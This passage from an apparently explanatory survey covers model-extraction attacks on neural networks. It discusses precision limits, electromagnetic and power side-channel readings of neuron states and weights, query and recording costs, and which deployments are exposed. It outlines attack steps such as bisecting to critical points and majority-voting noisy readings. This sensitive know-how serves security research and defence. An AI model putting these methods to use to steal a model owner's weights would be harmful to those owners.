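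However, the claim assumes that the network and the attacker both calculate with infinite precision. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that much deeper networks may need more than 64 bits of precision, whereas large language models tend to use 16.

The claim also assumes that every important neuron has critical points the attacker can find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not expect this to be a problem, because they saw neurons that were almost always active only in freshly initialised networks, never in the ones they had trained. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* reports such neurons in trained networks. How common they are evidently depends on the network and its training, so not finding them in a few networks is weak evidence that others lack them.

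Bruce Schneier called the 2024 attack more theoretical than practical, and that has so far proved accurate for large models. The complete attacks that followed worked on networks with no commercial value, which the researchers had trained themselves on standard datasets. The one result on production language models, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, recovered only the last layer.

Schneier's verdict is out of date for small networks that return precise scores. I think it still holds for production language models, mainly because of low precision and transformer layers, and faster computers wouldn't help with either.

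### Reading neurons from outside the chip

An attacker with physical access to the device can avoid some of these limits. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) placed an electromagnetic probe near a microcontroller and used the signal to tell whether a chosen neuron was active.

The software on the chip computes the ReLU in constant time, so its running time doesn't depend on the neuron's value. It turns the value's sign into a mask of either 32 ones, which keeps the value, or 32 zeros, which erases it. The two masks probably produce noticeably different signals. The researchers sorted 10,000 recordings into two clusters without knowing which cluster contained the active neurons.

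Knowing whether two inputs leave a neuron in the same state makes extraction much simpler:

- To find a critical point, the attacker takes two inputs that put the neuron in different states and keeps halving the segment between them. This takes about 40 readings.
- The attacker knows which neuron each critical point belongs to, so there is no need to sort the points and no risk of adding false neurons.
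- By comparing the states of two neurons, the attacker can align their signs, which leaves a single guess for the whole layer.

The network's answers matter only for the output layer, so hiding or rounding the scores does not protect the hidden layers. The main results were:

| Network | Arithmetic | Parameters | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3072\text{-}256^{(3)}\text{-}64\text{-}10$ | 64-bit | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
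| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 32-bit | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 (convolutional) | 32-bit | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

These figures assume that every reading is correct. In the real measurements, a single recording gave the right state 85.9% of the time. At that rate, only 0.2% of searches would get all 40 readings right. Taking the majority of 13 recordings raises reading accuracy to 99.9% and the share of correct critical points to 96%, but the attack on the largest network would then need about 870 million recordings. That network could not have run from the board's own 2 MB of flash memory, because its weights take up 6.9 MB.

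The copies are also not exact. Coqueret and colleagues trained the output layer on the target's labels, which caused most of the disagreement between the MobileNetV1 copy and its target. With the true output layer, that copy agreed with the target on 99.56% of images. In the largest network, at least one hidden weight was off by about 5. The copies were still good enough for preparing attacks on the target. When the researchers used a standard method to alter images so that a copy misclassified them, the target also misclassified 97% to 99% of them.

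Errors still compound across layers when the attack uses a side channel. In a 64-bit version of the shortened MobileNetV1, the largest weight error grew from $2^{-46.6}$ in the first layer to $2^{-15.3}$ in the eleventh, a loss of about three bits per layer. In the $3072\text{-}256^{(3)}\text{-}64\text{-}10$ network, the error did not grow with depth when the attack on each layer was given the exact weights of the earlier layers. Refining each layer's weights before attacking the next, as the 2020 attack does, might reduce the loss, but Coqueret and colleagues left this for future work.

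Qaiss and colleagues studied a more ambitious side-channel attack, which guesses each weight from the power a chip uses while it adds up a neuron's inputs. They simulated the measurements and at first left out all noise. Even then, the number of recordings needed for a copy as accurate as the original rose steeply:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
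| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so depth probably explains most of the difference between them. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 recordings, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The ResNet-18 attempt cost more than \$5,000 in computing.

The attack failed in the first two layers under realistic noise. Qaiss and colleagues matched their noise level to earlier measurements of a graphics processor in an edge device. With 12 million recordings of a trained image classifier, they recovered 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second layer's.

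The two studies are consistent with each other. Coqueret and colleagues needed only one bit per neuron, from a simple chip whose ReLU steps they could pick out in the signal. Qaiss and colleagues tried to read the exact value of every partial sum, with noise typical of a processor that does many calculations at once. The natural next experiment would be to try reading ReLU states from a graphics processor, which neither team did.

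### Who is exposed now

Small models that return precise numbers are the most exposed. According to Liu and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions and decision trees from deployed prediction services in 2016, using the high-precision confidence values the services returned. A fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer is only slightly better protected if it computes in 64 bits and accepts arbitrary inputs. The owner of such a model should assume that a determined customer can obtain the weights.

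Models on devices the attacker holds are exposed in more ways, because queries are free, nobody is watching for suspicious inputs, and the attacker can measure the chip. The framework that ran the networks on Coqueret and colleagues' board is not designed for secure deployment. Attackers can also cause faults in the hardware and study the results. Coqueret and colleagues note that earlier fault attacks extracted networks as complex as ResNet-34 and VGG-11 with 8-bit weights, though these attacks work only on certain memory hardware and use some of the training or test data.

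An incomplete extraction from a device can still be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they recovered, the less training data they needed to match the target's accuracy, and the more often adversarial images made using the copy also fooled the target.

Encrypted inference hides the user's input from the model's owner, so the owner can't easily reject strange inputs or notice that thousands of them lie along a line. The user often receives exact outputs, and the fixed-point wraparound that Zhang and colleagues exploit makes these more revealing. Their improved sign test found every sign in their benchmark networks with 30% to 74% fewer queries than the neuron wiggle. The owner can still limit queries, and can round the outputs if the protocol allows it.
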